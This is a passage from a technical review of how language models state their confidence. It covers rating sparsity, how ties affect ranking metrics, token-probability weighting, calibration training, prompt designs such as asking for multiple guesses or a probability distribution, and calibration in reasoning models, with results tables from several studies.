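The advantage on questions with several right answers also depended on the training set. When Lin and colleagues trained on multiplication and division instead, the squared error was 36.3 for the stated numbers, barely better than 37.4 for the answer probability. GPT-3 seldom got more than half of those training questions right, so few of the confidence labels were high. The researchers suspected that the model wrote a percentage only if that exact number had appeared in training.

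They also checked whether GPT-3 had only learned that large numbers make sums harder. A simple statistical model that used only the number of digits, the operation and the number format almost matched GPT-3's stated confidence in words on questions with several right answers, with an error of 29.7 against 29.0. On multiplication and division its error was much higher, at 17.7 against 12.7, so GPT-3 had learned more than these surface cues. GPT-3 probably already represented something about the reliability of its answers, because fifty solved examples in the prompt worked nearly as well as fine-tuning.

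### A few round numbers

Current chat models will rate their confidence without special training, but they use very little of the scale. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) asked Qwen3-32B to label the 872 film review sentences in the SST-2 test set as positive or negative and to give its confidence from 0 to 100. The model used only eight values: 60, 65, 70, 75, 85, 90, 95 and 98. More than half of the ratings were 95.

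Across four classification tasks, the five most common ratings made up on average 92% of Qwen's output and 96% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Letting the models reason first lowered these shares only to 89% and 90%.

Dai and Wang found the same pattern in newer and larger models. They tested six, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on general knowledge, school mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions. Each model used between 15 and 28 of the 101 possible ratings, and its three most common ratings covered 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 68% of its answers a rating of 100, and 79% of those were right. GPT-5.2 most often gave a rating of 95, and 85% of those answers were right.

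Small chat models can give nearly the same confidence rating to every answer. Cacioli asked seven models with 3 to 9 billion parameters 524 trivia questions each. On average, 91.7% of their ratings were 95% or higher, and Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B never gave a rating below 50%. The AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, so the few lower ratings were somewhat informative, but a program that acts on the ratings would treat nearly all answers alike. The study used one short prompt and always took the most likely token, so a fuller prompt might get more informative ratings from the same models.

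Cacioli's *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), a follow-up on Gemma 3 4B, shows that the model's confidence ratings leave out information about correctness that its token probabilities contain. The model rated 97.7% of its trivia answers near the top of the scale, although only 57.2% were right. The ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.554, while a score based on how widely the model spread its probability across possible first tokens had an AUROC of 0.701 on the same answers.

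Cacioli then tried to train the model to give better ratings. He sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 questions, counted how many were correct, and used the count to set a target between 5% and 95%. The first attempt kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, so nearly all the targets were high, and the AUROC fell to 0.509. A second attempt, not part of the original plan, kept every question and reached 0.774.

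The trained model almost always stated its confidence as either 5% or 95%. Its answers were right 22% of the time at 5% and 77% of the time at 95%, so the ratings sorted answers into two useful groups but were badly calibrated in both. Accuracy also fell by 7.5 percentage points.

### What ties do to a ranking

When many answers share a rating, a user has few thresholds to choose from. On the film reviews, rejecting the 23.6% of Qwen's answers with the lowest ratings left the rest 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, a user had to move to the next threshold and reject 39.7%.

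Ties also limit the AUROC, which counts a tied pair as half correct. If 80% of the pairs of one right and one wrong answer are tied, a score that orders all the remaining pairs correctly reaches only 0.60.

Other ranking measures can favor scores with many ties instead. Merdjanovska and colleagues studied the accuracy-rejection curve, which plots the accuracy of the remaining answers as a researcher rejects larger and larger shares of the least confident ones. By convention, the curve ends at an accuracy of 1 when no answers remain. A higher area under the curve (AUARC) is better. A score with many ties gives only a few points on the curve, so the area depends on how the researcher fills the gaps between them.

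Suppose a model is right 65% of the time and states 95% confidence in every answer. The user can only keep all the answers or none, so the curve has two points, an accuracy of 0.65 with nothing rejected and 1 with everything rejected. The area under a straight line between them is 0.825, which is high for a score that contains no information. The area under a stepped curve, which stays at 0.65 until a new threshold is available, is 0.65, the same as random confidence would give.

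The choice reordered the methods in the experiments. These are averages for Qwen3-32B over the four tasks:

| Score | AUARC, straight lines | AUARC, steps |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence, two guesses requested | 0.757 | 0.731 |
| Stated confidence, mean of four samples | 0.741 | 0.734 |
| Token probability of the chosen label | 0.723 | 0.723 |

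Agreement among repeated samples, often called consistency sampling, fell from first place to last. Four samples can produce at most four different scores, so most of its apparent advantage came from the straight lines. Label token probabilities almost never tie, and their result did not change. Merdjanovska and colleagues found straight-line versions in the public code of several earlier studies, so those studies may rank repeated sampling and stated confidence too high.

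### Changing the scale

One way to try to get more varied ratings is to change the scale. Dai and Wang compared five scales, which started at 0 and ended at 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100, and recommend 0–20. Their main measure is "metacognitive efficiency", a ratio from psychology intended to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, relative to the best possible separation. It was highest on the 0–20 scale for all seven models in this comparison, exceeding its value on the 0–100 scale by 0.03 to 0.08.

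That evidence is weaker than it looks. The paper computes both the numerator and the denominator of the ratio from the shares of right and wrong answers above a confidence threshold, so it is unclear what the ratio adds to AUROC. The improvement in ECE also depends on how the answers are binned. For Llama-4-Maverick on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, moving to the 0–20 scale cut ECE from 0.115 to 0.082 with bins of equal width, but only from 0.078 to 0.075 with an equal number of answers in each bin.

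Other studies found little benefit from a short scale. In the classification experiments, Qwen's AUARC was 0.716 when it stated its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9 and 0.713 when it used percentages. Most of its ratings on the film reviews were 8 or 9.

Unusual scales made the ratings worse. When Dai and Wang defined 60 as no confidence and 100 as certainty, the models crowded their ratings near the top instead of spreading them over the new range, and GPT-5.2's efficiency fell from 0.92 to 0.69. On a scale from 3 to 38, Qwen3-30B gave ratings clearly outside the range in 21% of replies. Every model still chose multiples of five more than half the time, which suggests that ratings partly reflect which numbers are common in the training text.

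### Weighting ratings by token probability

The written rating is only one of the numbers that the model could have written at that point. When token probabilities are available, a researcher can average all the possible ratings $v$, weighting each by its probability $P(v)$:

$$c = \sum_v P(v)\, v$$

Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.6 to the rating 95%, 0.2 to 90% and 0.2 to 60%. It will usually write 95%, but the weighted score is 0.6 × 95 + 0.2 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 87%. If the model also writes 95% for another answer, but is almost certain of that rating, the weighted score will be close to 95%. The weighted score can therefore distinguish between answers that have the same written rating.

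Lin and colleagues used an early version of this with the five likeliest tokens. On questions with several right answers, it reduced the squared error of the trained number ratings from 22.0 to 21.5. The error for word ratings, which had only five levels, fell from 29.0 to 26.0. On multiplication and division, the error fell by 0.5 for numbers and did not change for words.

The calculation is harder if the model writes each digit as a separate token, as Qwen does. Merdjanovska and colleagues average the tens digit and the units digit separately and add the results:

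$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(x_1 = d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(x_2 = d)$$

Here $x_1$ is the first digit and $x_2$ the second. The result is approximate because the interface reports second-digit probabilities only for the first digit that the model actually wrote. In the example, the first digit is 9 with probability 0.8 and 6 with probability 0.2, which contributes 84. After a 9, the second digit is 5 with probability 0.75, which contributes 3.75. The total is 87.75 instead of 87, because the formula applies the second-digit probabilities after a 9 to the 60% rating as well. The error is small because the first digit counts for much more than the second. The formula can't represent a rating of 100, which needs separate handling.

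In their tests with Qwen3-32B, weighting raised the number of distinct scores on the film reviews from 8 to 630. To reach 98% accuracy, a user had to reject 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. The average gain over all four tasks was smaller. Cost is the number of tokens processed, relative to asking for the label alone.

| Score | AUARC, steps | AUROC | ECE | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.661 | 0.235 | 1.7 |
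| Stated confidence, weighted | 0.736 | 0.670 | 0.234 | 1.7 |
| Stated confidence, mean of four samples | 0.734 | 0.678 | 0.238 | 6.8 |
| Stated confidence, two guesses requested | 0.731 | 0.689 | 0.202 | 2.3 |

Weighting ratings by their token probabilities breaks ties without extra compute, but it leaves overconfidence almost unchanged, moving the ECE by only 0.001. Asking for two guesses gave a better AUROC and ECE. Where the interface doesn't provide token probabilities, the mean of several sampled ratings can be used instead, though it takes more compute. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaging four ratings raised the AUARC from 0.771 to 0.790.

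### Training on the distribution of ratings

*ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used the same distribution to train a model. The method needs only a label for whether each answer was right, whereas Lin and colleagues needed a target percentage for every item, which they took from the model's accuracy on a whole group of questions.

The model first answers a question. At the point where the rating comes next, the researchers apply softmax to the permitted ratings alone, as with option letters. This gives a probability $P(v)$ for each rating $v$, written as a fraction between 0 and 1. With $y$ equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the training penalty is

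$$\text{penalty} = \sum_v P(v)\,(v - y)^2.$$

This is the average Brier score the model would get if it drew its rating at random from the distribution. In the earlier example, the penalty is 0.6 × 0.95² + 0.2 × 0.90² + 0.2 × 0.60² = 0.78 if the answer is wrong, and 0.04 if it is right.

With $c$ for the weighted score, the penalty splits into two parts:

$$\text{penalty} = (c - y)^2 + \sum_v P(v)\,(v - c)^2$$

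The first part is the squared error of the weighted score. The second measures how widely the ratings are spread, so training also pushes the model to settle on one rating. Li and colleagues prove that the average penalty is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the rating nearest to its true chance of being right. If training succeeds, the written rating is close to the weighted score, so weighting adds little.

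Three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were trained on 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. The models were then tested on that dataset and on four others covering mathematics, trivia, reasoning and common misconceptions.

| Model | ECE before | ECE after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.277 | 0.108 | 0.592 | 0.674 |
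| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.378 | 0.287 | 0.616 | 0.686 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.439 | 0.188 | 0.522 | 0.681 |

The gains were uneven. Qwen's ECE on HotpotQA was still 0.42 after training on that dataset, and Ministral's ratings on the reasoning set stayed near chance. Llama's answers became less accurate on all five datasets, by 0.4 to 4.4 percentage points. The choice of training questions also mattered. Llama's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.23 after training on school mathematics, compared with 0.04 after training on HotpotQA.

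ConfTuner was much better calibrated than P(True) on Llama before fine-tuning, with an average ECE of 0.108 against 0.343, but AUROC was nearly the same, at 0.674 and 0.669. On trivia, P(True) ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.775 against 0.682. Recalibrating P(True) might have closed much of the gap in ECE without fine-tuning.

The trained Llama could also rate another model's answers. Its ratings of GPT-4o's answers had an average ECE of 0.097, compared with 0.164 for GPT-4o's ratings of its own answers. Users could therefore get better-calibrated confidence scores for a commercial model that they can't train.

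### How much models differ

ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested the stated confidence of 15 commercial models, up to the Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 generations. They wrote 200 multiple-choice questions and kept them private, so that no model could have trained on them. A quarter involve imagining physical situations, a quarter precise calculation and a quarter recalling a specific word from a well-known text. The rest are practically unknowable, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a given date. The prompt asks for an answer and a probability from 0 to 100, and tells the model that 25 means a random guess among the four options. Each model answered every question three times. A volunteer with internet access also took the test, with one minute per question.

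The Brier scores ranged from 0.103 to 0.367. The table's fourth column gives the Brier score each participant would have received by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. This score equals accuracy × (1 − accuracy).

| Participant | Accuracy | Brier score | Brier score of a constant | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.069 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.086 |
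| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5, standard reasoning | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.067 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 57.8% | 0.251 | 0.244 | 0.169 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | 0.344 |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on the Brier score, but Gemini owed more of its result to accuracy. Claude's ratings improved on a constant rating by 0.079, and Gemini's by 0.040. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 did no better than a constant rating. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did much worse, because most of its ratings were either near 25% or above 80%, and its accuracy was about the same in both groups. It is newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a later release does not guarantee better ratings.

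The questions favour models that can tell a calculation from a blind guess, which is easier than spotting errors among questions that all look answerable. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, shared first place here but ranked fifth of six models by AUROC on Dai and Wang's ordinary test questions, where its ECE was 0.15.

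## Choosing the prompt for stated confidence

Besides setting the scale, a prompt for stated confidence can ask the model to rate its answer in the same reply or in a later turn, to rate one answer or several, to use numbers or words, and to give the rating at once or after weighing the alternatives. In the experiments so far, the choice that most often mattered was whether the model had to rate competing answers as well as its own.

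### Several guesses instead of one

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried these options on the chat models GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. They suspected that chat tuning had made token probabilities overconfident, and most providers did not release those probabilities. They asked 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which invite common misconceptions. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged whether each reply meant the same as the reference answer.

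For comparison, the researchers sampled ten answers per question and estimated the probability of the most common one. They also estimated P(True) by repeated sampling.

The multiple-guess prompt asks the model for its two or four best guesses, with a probability between 0 and 1 for each and no explanation. The guess with the highest probability counts as the answer, and its probability is the score. The idea comes from psychology research, which found that people became less overconfident after considering alternatives. The table gives the ECE for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

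| Method | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability, ten samples | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True), sampled | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| One guess, rated in the same reply | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Two guesses, same reply | 0.050 | 0.132 | 0.361 |
| Four guesses, same reply | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| One guess, rated in a second turn | 0.131 | 0.340 | 0.431 |
| Four guesses, second turn | 0.050 | 0.130 | 0.270 |
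| Short reasoning and one guess, second turn | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
| Phrase, with values from a survey | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |

Asking for four guesses gave less than half the ECE of the answer probability on all three sets. On trivia, a single stated guess gave most of the improvement, while the harder sets needed four guesses.

On trivia, though, the gain came mostly from better-scaled probabilities. After temperature scaling, the Brier score was 0.142 for the answer probability and 0.144 for four guesses, so fitting one constant helped about as much as using the better prompt. Four guesses still scored better on SciQ (0.209 against 0.223) and by a wider margin on TruthfulQA (0.284 against 0.345).

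On every set, rating a single guess in a second turn gave worse results than rating it in the same reply. This evidence is thin, because Tian and colleagues report second-turn results only for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

A short chain of thought did not consistently lower ECE either. The researchers tried asking for a one-sentence explanation before the answer or just before the rating. The result does not cover models that reason at length before answering.

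For ratings in words, the model chose from a list of phrases running from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". The researchers turned each phrase into a number using a survey of 123 people. With these values, on all three sets, phrases had a lower ECE than a single numerical guess for GPT-3.5 Turbo and a higher ECE for Claude 2. The researchers also replaced the survey values with the accuracy observed for each phrase on other questions from the same set. That cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's ECE on TruthfulQA to 0.125, but it is a form of recalibration and requires labelled answers.

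### Better calibration with a worse ranking

A lower ECE did not always come with a better ranking. Tian and colleagues measured ranking by the area under the accuracy-coverage curve, which is the accuracy-rejection curve with its horizontal axis reversed.

The paper abbreviates this area to AUC, but it is not AUROC. Random scores get an area about equal to the model's accuracy instead of 0.5, so an area of 0.80 is no better than random for a model that is right 80% of the time but quite good for one that is right 60% of the time.

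On TriviaQA, having the model state one guess with its confidence, instead of drawing ten samples, cut ECE from 0.074 to 0.049 for Claude 1 and from 0.151 to 0.071 for Llama-2-70B-Chat. But the area under the curve also fell, from 0.915 to 0.839 for Claude 1 and from 0.865 to 0.793 for Llama. The Brier score after temperature scaling got worse too, rising from 0.117 to 0.160 for Claude 1 and from 0.156 to 0.186 for Llama. Ten samples would therefore have been better for choosing the least reliable answers to pass to a human.

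Some of the drop may come from the answers themselves. The sampling method returns the most common of ten answers, which tends to be more accurate than a single reply, and a more accurate set of answers has a larger area.

For the Claude models, the researchers kept the interface's default sampling setting, which draws only from the most likely tokens that together make up 70% of the probability. This removes unlikely answers and inflates agreement among the sampled answers, so the ECE for Claude's answer probability was probably higher than it would have been with full sampling.

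### Five prompts on harder tasks

In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 and the small open model Vicuna on mathematics, dates, counting, common sense, law and business ethics. When asked only for an answer and a confidence, the models mostly gave confidences that were multiples of five between 80 and 100, whether their answers were right or wrong. Average ECE ranged from 0.520 for GPT-3 to 0.180 for GPT-4, and average AUROC ranged from 0.513 to 0.627.

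They compared this plain prompt with four others:

- **Step by step:** the model reasons before it gives its answer and rating.
- **Self-probing:** a separate chat session shows the model the question and its answer, and asks how likely the answer is to be correct.
- **Multi-step:** the model rates each step of its reasoning, and the researchers multiply the ratings. Five steps at 95% give 77%.
- **Several guesses:** the prompt from Tian and colleagues.

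No prompt was best everywhere. Asking for several guesses worked best on GPT-3.5, and self-probing had the most consistent advantage on GPT-4. Telling the model to be "confident" or "cautious" made almost no difference (ECEs of 0.274 and 0.281).

ECE often improved because the answers got better, with no improvement in the ratings. On the GSM8K mathematics problems, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 28% to 80% and cut its ECE from 0.66 to 0.10. Its ratings were high with or without the reasoning, so ECE fell because accuracy rose closer to them. AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55. GPT-4 rated every answer 100% on the same problems and reached an ECE of 0.064, because 93.6% of its answers were right.

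The multiple-guess prompt works poorly on calculations because it forbids any explanation. GPT-3.5 solved only 22.8% of the GSM8K problems with it. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is also unclear, since one table in the paper gives 0.196 and another gives 0.398.

### Combining ratings with repeated samples

Xiong and colleagues also drew five replies per question by repeating the same prompt, paraphrasing the question or adding a misleading hint, on the theory that a model that can answer the question will keep giving the same answer. With a step-by-step prompt on GPT-3.5, using agreement among five replies to the same prompt raised the AUROC on GSM8K from 0.548 to 0.927. The average over five tasks rose from 0.564 to 0.730.

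The ratings can also serve as weights. If reply $i$ gives answer $a_i$ with rating $C_i$, the score of answer $a$ is the share of the total rating that went to it:

$$c(a) = \frac{\sum_{i:\,a_i = a} C_i}{\sum_i C_i}$$

Suppose three replies answer 12, with ratings of 90, 80 and 90, and two answer 15, with ratings of 60 and 80. The confidence in 12 is 3/5 = 0.60 by plain agreement and 260/400 = 0.65 when each reply is weighted by its rating. On GPT-3.5, this weighting cut average ECE from 0.187 to 0.148 but raised AUROC only from 0.730 to 0.745, so nearly all the ability to rank answers came from asking the question repeatedly.

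Another method, Pair-Rank, uses only the order in which the model lists its guesses, not the ratings. It fits probabilities $P$ to those orders, assuming that answer $u$ comes before answer $v$ with probability $P(u)/(P(u)+P(v))$. On GPT-4 it had the lowest average ECE, at 0.069 compared with 0.120 for plain agreement. The researchers recommend several guesses with five repeats, then Pair-Rank when the exact value of the score matters and weighting when the goal is to spot errors. Their GPT-4 results give little support for using weighting to spot errors. Average AUROC was 0.669 for both weighting and plain agreement and 0.676 for Pair-Rank, and on GSM8K weighting scored 0.41, worse than chance.

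Xiong and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities only on GPT-3, the model that was worst at stating its confidence. They computed the product and the geometric mean of the token probabilities over the whole reply, and the probability of the answer tokens alone. The probability of the answer tokens gave a higher AUROC than stated confidence in nine of ten comparisons. They call the gap narrow, at 0.522 to 0.605, but an AUROC of 0.522 is barely better than guessing.

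The ECE results were mixed and sometimes misleading. With step-by-step replies, the ECE of the product of token probabilities matched the model's accuracy to within 0.001 on four of five tasks, as happens when the product over a long reply shrinks to almost zero for every answer.

### Rating competing answers separately

Two methods from 2025 develop the idea that a rating should take rival answers into account, but in opposite ways. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, have the model rate each rival in a separate prompt. Their starting point is that a model that knows little about a subject tends to accept whatever claim the prompt presents, a weakness they call suggestibility. Such a model might give 60% to the claim that an actor was born in 1980 and, asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990.

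Their correction assumes that suggestibility multiplies the ratings of all rival claims by the same factor. The underlying probabilities of answers that exclude one another add up to 1, so the sum of the stated ratings reveals the factor, and dividing by the sum removes it. For an answer $a$ with stated rating $f(a)$ and a set $D$ of rivals,

$$f_{\text{norm}}(a) = \frac{f(a)}{\max\bigl(1,\; f(a) + \sum_{d \in D} w_d\, f(d)\bigr)}.$$

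If the model also gives 30% to 1985, the ratings add up to 1.5 and the score for 1980 falls from 0.60 to 0.40. The maximum in the denominator keeps the formula from raising a rating when the model gives low ratings to all the answers. The weight $w_d$ reduces the influence of rivals that repeat one another or don't contradict the answer, as judged by a small separate model trained to tell whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. Without these weights, a version that used P(True) in place of stated ratings did much worse, with an ECE of 0.358 against 0.171.

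The full method, DINCo, averages the corrected rating with agreement among repeated samples. The table shows results on 1,000 TriviaQA questions when the model states its confidence as a percentage. DINCo used five rivals and five samples.

| Score | Qwen3-8B, ECE | Qwen3-8B, AUROC | Llama-3.2-3B, ECE | Llama-3.2-3B, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated rating | 0.310 | 0.791 | 0.226 | 0.773 |
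| Ten guesses in one reply | 0.341 | 0.604 | 0.146 | 0.678 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.065 | 0.808 |
| Rating corrected for rivals | 0.232 | 0.870 | 0.183 | 0.825 |
| DINCo | 0.117 | 0.857 | 0.037 | 0.857 |

Across the four small models tested on trivia, DINCo's ECE was on average 0.196 lower than the single rating's. On claims taken from model-written biographies, Qwen3-8B's ECE was 0.045 with DINCo and 0.162 with agreement among samples.

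The gains shrink when only text is available. The researchers tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions chosen to be hard for leading models. In the text-only version, the model lists the rival answers itself and states a percentage for each. For GPT-4.1, DINCo had a better ECE than agreement among samples (0.161 against 0.220) but a worse AUROC (0.605 against 0.750). Gemini showed the same pattern.

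They also found that a long list of guesses can work worse than one separate rating. On both Qwen models, ten guesses in one reply gave a higher ECE and a lower AUROC.

### One distribution over all the answers

In *Don't Miss the Forest for the Trees*, Wang, Ma and Liu (2025) ask the model to reason step by step, list the possible answers and give each a probability, all in one reply. The probabilities must add up to 1. For multiple-choice questions, the list contains every option. For open questions, it contains fewer than five candidates and always "None of the above", whose probability covers all unlisted answers.

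They compared this prompt with asking for a single rating and with asking for two guesses, and let the model reason first in all three cases. These are the results for GPT-4.1 on up to 1,000 questions per set, ordered from the easiest set, where it got 94% right, to the hardest, where it got about 40% right.

| Questions | ECE, one rating | ECE, two guesses | ECE, distribution | AUROC, one rating | AUROC, distribution |
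|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 0.053 | 0.041 | 0.073 | 0.679 | 0.812 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 0.172 | 0.092 | 0.045 | 0.715 | 0.812 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 0.290 | 0.206 | 0.170 | 0.728 | 0.772 |
| MedCaseReasoning (diagnosis) | 0.263 | 0.165 | 0.030 | 0.629 | 0.663 |
| MedXpertQA (expert medicine) | 0.564 | 0.402 | 0.290 | 0.551 | 0.656 |

The distribution did better than the single rating on both measures everywhere except on MedQA, where its ECE was higher. When a model is nearly always right, having to assign some probability to wrong options probably makes its ratings less accurate. DeepSeek-V3's ECE on MedQA also rose, from 0.029 to 0.096.

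Requiring the probabilities to add up to 1 seems to matter more than the number of answers. On MMLU-Pro, the small model Qwen3-4B had an ECE of 0.230 with two guesses and 0.216 with a guess for every option, but 0.091 with a distribution that had to add up to 1. A longer prompt that told the model to consider alternatives and sources of uncertainty did no better.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin object to prompts of this kind because a model can make its numbers add up by simple arithmetic without having consistent beliefs. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a model did this on a question with nine options. It first gave its favourite 0.60, but its ratings added up to 1.15, so it cut the five least likely options from 0.05 to 0.02 each and left the 0.60 alone. Even so, the prompt had already lowered the favourite's rating, which was 0.98 with the single-rating prompt and 0.95 with the two-guess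 prompt, where the runner-up got 0.35. The method may work mainly by making the model use the middle of the scale. Neither study tested the other's method, so they don't show whether separate or joint ratings are better.

The distribution prompt failed on olympiad mathematics, where a line of reasoning usually leads to one result, leaving no natural alternatives to list. Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 73.4% to 67.0%, its ECE rose from 0.239 to 0.305 and its AUROC dropped from 0.741 to 0.653. Reinforcement learning on other mathematics problems, which rewarded correct answers and penalized poor confidence ratings, brought accuracy back to 74.0% and ECE down to 0.205.

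### Rewording the prompt or the answer

Rewording a good prompt can still change its confidence scores. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the scores change when the wording changes but the meaning does not. The study tested nine models, from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 to GPT-4o, on four sets of factual questions.

For stated confidence, the robustness test kept the answer fixed and used seven rating prompts. The prompts differed in scale (0 to 1, 0 to 10 or a percentage), key word ("probability", "certainty" or "confidence") and format (numbers, phrases or lettered phrases). Robustness is 1 minus the average standard deviation of the scores given to the same answer, so higher is better. Random scores get a robustness of 0.728.

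Stated confidence had the lowest average robustness of the five methods, at 0.904, so an answer's rating typically varied by about 0.10 across prompts. The answer probability reached 0.916 and P(True) 0.939. GPT-4o's ratings were fairly steady, with a robustness of 0.945, but the smallest OLMo-2 model, at 0.751, did little better than random scores. Even GPT-4o's rating of one of its answers ranged from 5% to 95% depending on the prompt. Changing the scale or the key word affected the ratings less than switching to phrases did, and lettered phrases caused the most problems for smaller models.

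The comparison is slightly unfair to stated confidence. For the other methods, the researchers reworded only the instruction to answer the question, not any rating prompt. When they did the same for stated confidence, its robustness rose to 0.968, higher than that of the answer probability or P(True). High robustness also doesn't prove that a score is good. Platt scaling raised the robustness of the answer probability from 0.916 to 0.984 largely by squeezing the scores into a narrower range.

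Xia and colleagues then sampled several answers to each question and tested whether the score changed when the meaning of the answer changed. Stated confidence barely changed. Its average sensitivity, meaning how much more scores differed between answers with different meanings than between equivalent answers, was 0.065, compared with 0.091 for random scores, 0.194 for the answer probability and 0.229 for P(True). When asked for the genre of *Amen*, a television sitcom, Mistral Large gave ratings between 85% and 95% to five different answers, including drama, rap, rock and reggae. Sensitivity doesn't measure whether the better answer gets the higher score, but a rating that hardly depends on the answer can't help a program choose between two candidates. The study did not test scores based on repeated sampling.

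### What to try first

For short factual questions, a reasonable first prompt lets the model reason briefly, then asks for two to four candidate answers plus "None of the above", with probabilities that add up to 1. This takes one call and doesn't require token probabilities. For calculations and proofs, a safer approach is to let the model work out one answer and then rate it. If the main purpose is to find likely errors and five calls per question are feasible, measuring agreement among the five answers usually helps more than improving the rating prompt.

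It is worth testing any such prompt against a plain request for one answer and one rating, on a few hundred labelled questions from the actual task. The test should measure accuracy and AUROC as well as ECE, because a prompt can lower ECE by improving the answers while the ratings stay uninformative, or it can improve the ratings but make the answers worse, as the ban on explanations did for GPT-3.5's arithmetic. Easy questions need a separate check, because a prompt that corrects overconfidence on hard questions can make the model underconfident on those it nearly always gets right.

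Once the prompt is chosen, its wording should stay fixed, because any change requires a new recalibration. A recalibration fitted to a model's percentages may be wrong when the same model answers in phrases, or when someone makes small edits to the instructions.

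## Stating confidence after long reasoning

The prompts compared so far ask for a few lines of reasoning at most. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, learn to write a long reasoning trace before answering, in which they try several approaches, check results and abandon earlier steps. A confidence rating written after the trace can reflect its contents, such as a failed check or a rival answer that the model never ruled out. But the token probability of the final answer becomes less useful, because the trace has usually stated the answer already and the model only has to copy it.

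### The answer's probability after a trace

In Ma and colleagues' arithmetic tests, the Qwen models' final numbers behaved as if they all had a probability of about 1, right or wrong. A score averaged over the whole reply avoids the copying problem but can fail to separate right replies from wrong ones. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tests such a score on mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B solved in some but not all of ten attempts. The researchers chose 300 problems at each success rate from 10% to 90% and kept one right and one wrong reply to each, 5,400 replies in all. The geometric mean of the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance, and 91% of the scores lay between 0.7 and 0.9. The Brier score was 0.332, worse than the 0.25 that comes from giving every reply a score of 0.5.

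This test is hard because it pairs right and wrong replies to the same problems, so a score can't do well just by being lower on difficult problems, as it could on an ordinary test set. Still, this score is almost no help in judging whether a particular attempt succeeded.

### How a trace can improve the rating

In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared six open reasoning models with non-reasoning counterparts from the same four model families, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets, two with short factual questions (TriviaQA and NonambigQA) and four with difficult multiple-choice questions. The researchers prompted each model to reason about the question, then about its confidence, and finally to choose one of ten confidence phrases, each listed with its probability range.

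The researchers report that the reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. Their full tables support 32, because R1-Distill-Qwen had a slightly higher ECE than Qwen2.5 on one mathematics set (0.105 against 0.094). The tables also give identical figures for QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode, so one model's figures were probably copied by mistake.

The factual questions give the clearest evidence about the ratings, because reasoning hardly changes accuracy on them. R1-Distill-Qwen answered 72.7% of the TriviaQA questions correctly and Qwen2.5 answered 71.8%, so a lower ECE has to come from better ratings. Yoon and colleagues also repeated the test with a prompt that asked for a probability instead of one of the ten phrases.

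| Prompt and questions | ECE, Qwen2.5 | ECE, R1-Distill-Qwen | AUROC, Qwen2.5 | AUROC, R1-Distill-Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten phrases, TriviaQA | 0.129 | 0.042 | 0.769 | 0.782 |
| Ten phrases, NonambigQA | 0.297 | 0.195 | 0.720 | 0.749 |
| Bare number, TriviaQA | 0.195 | 0.184 | 0.735 | 0.806 |
| Bare number, NonambigQA | 0.374 | 0.380 | 0.672 | 0.770 |

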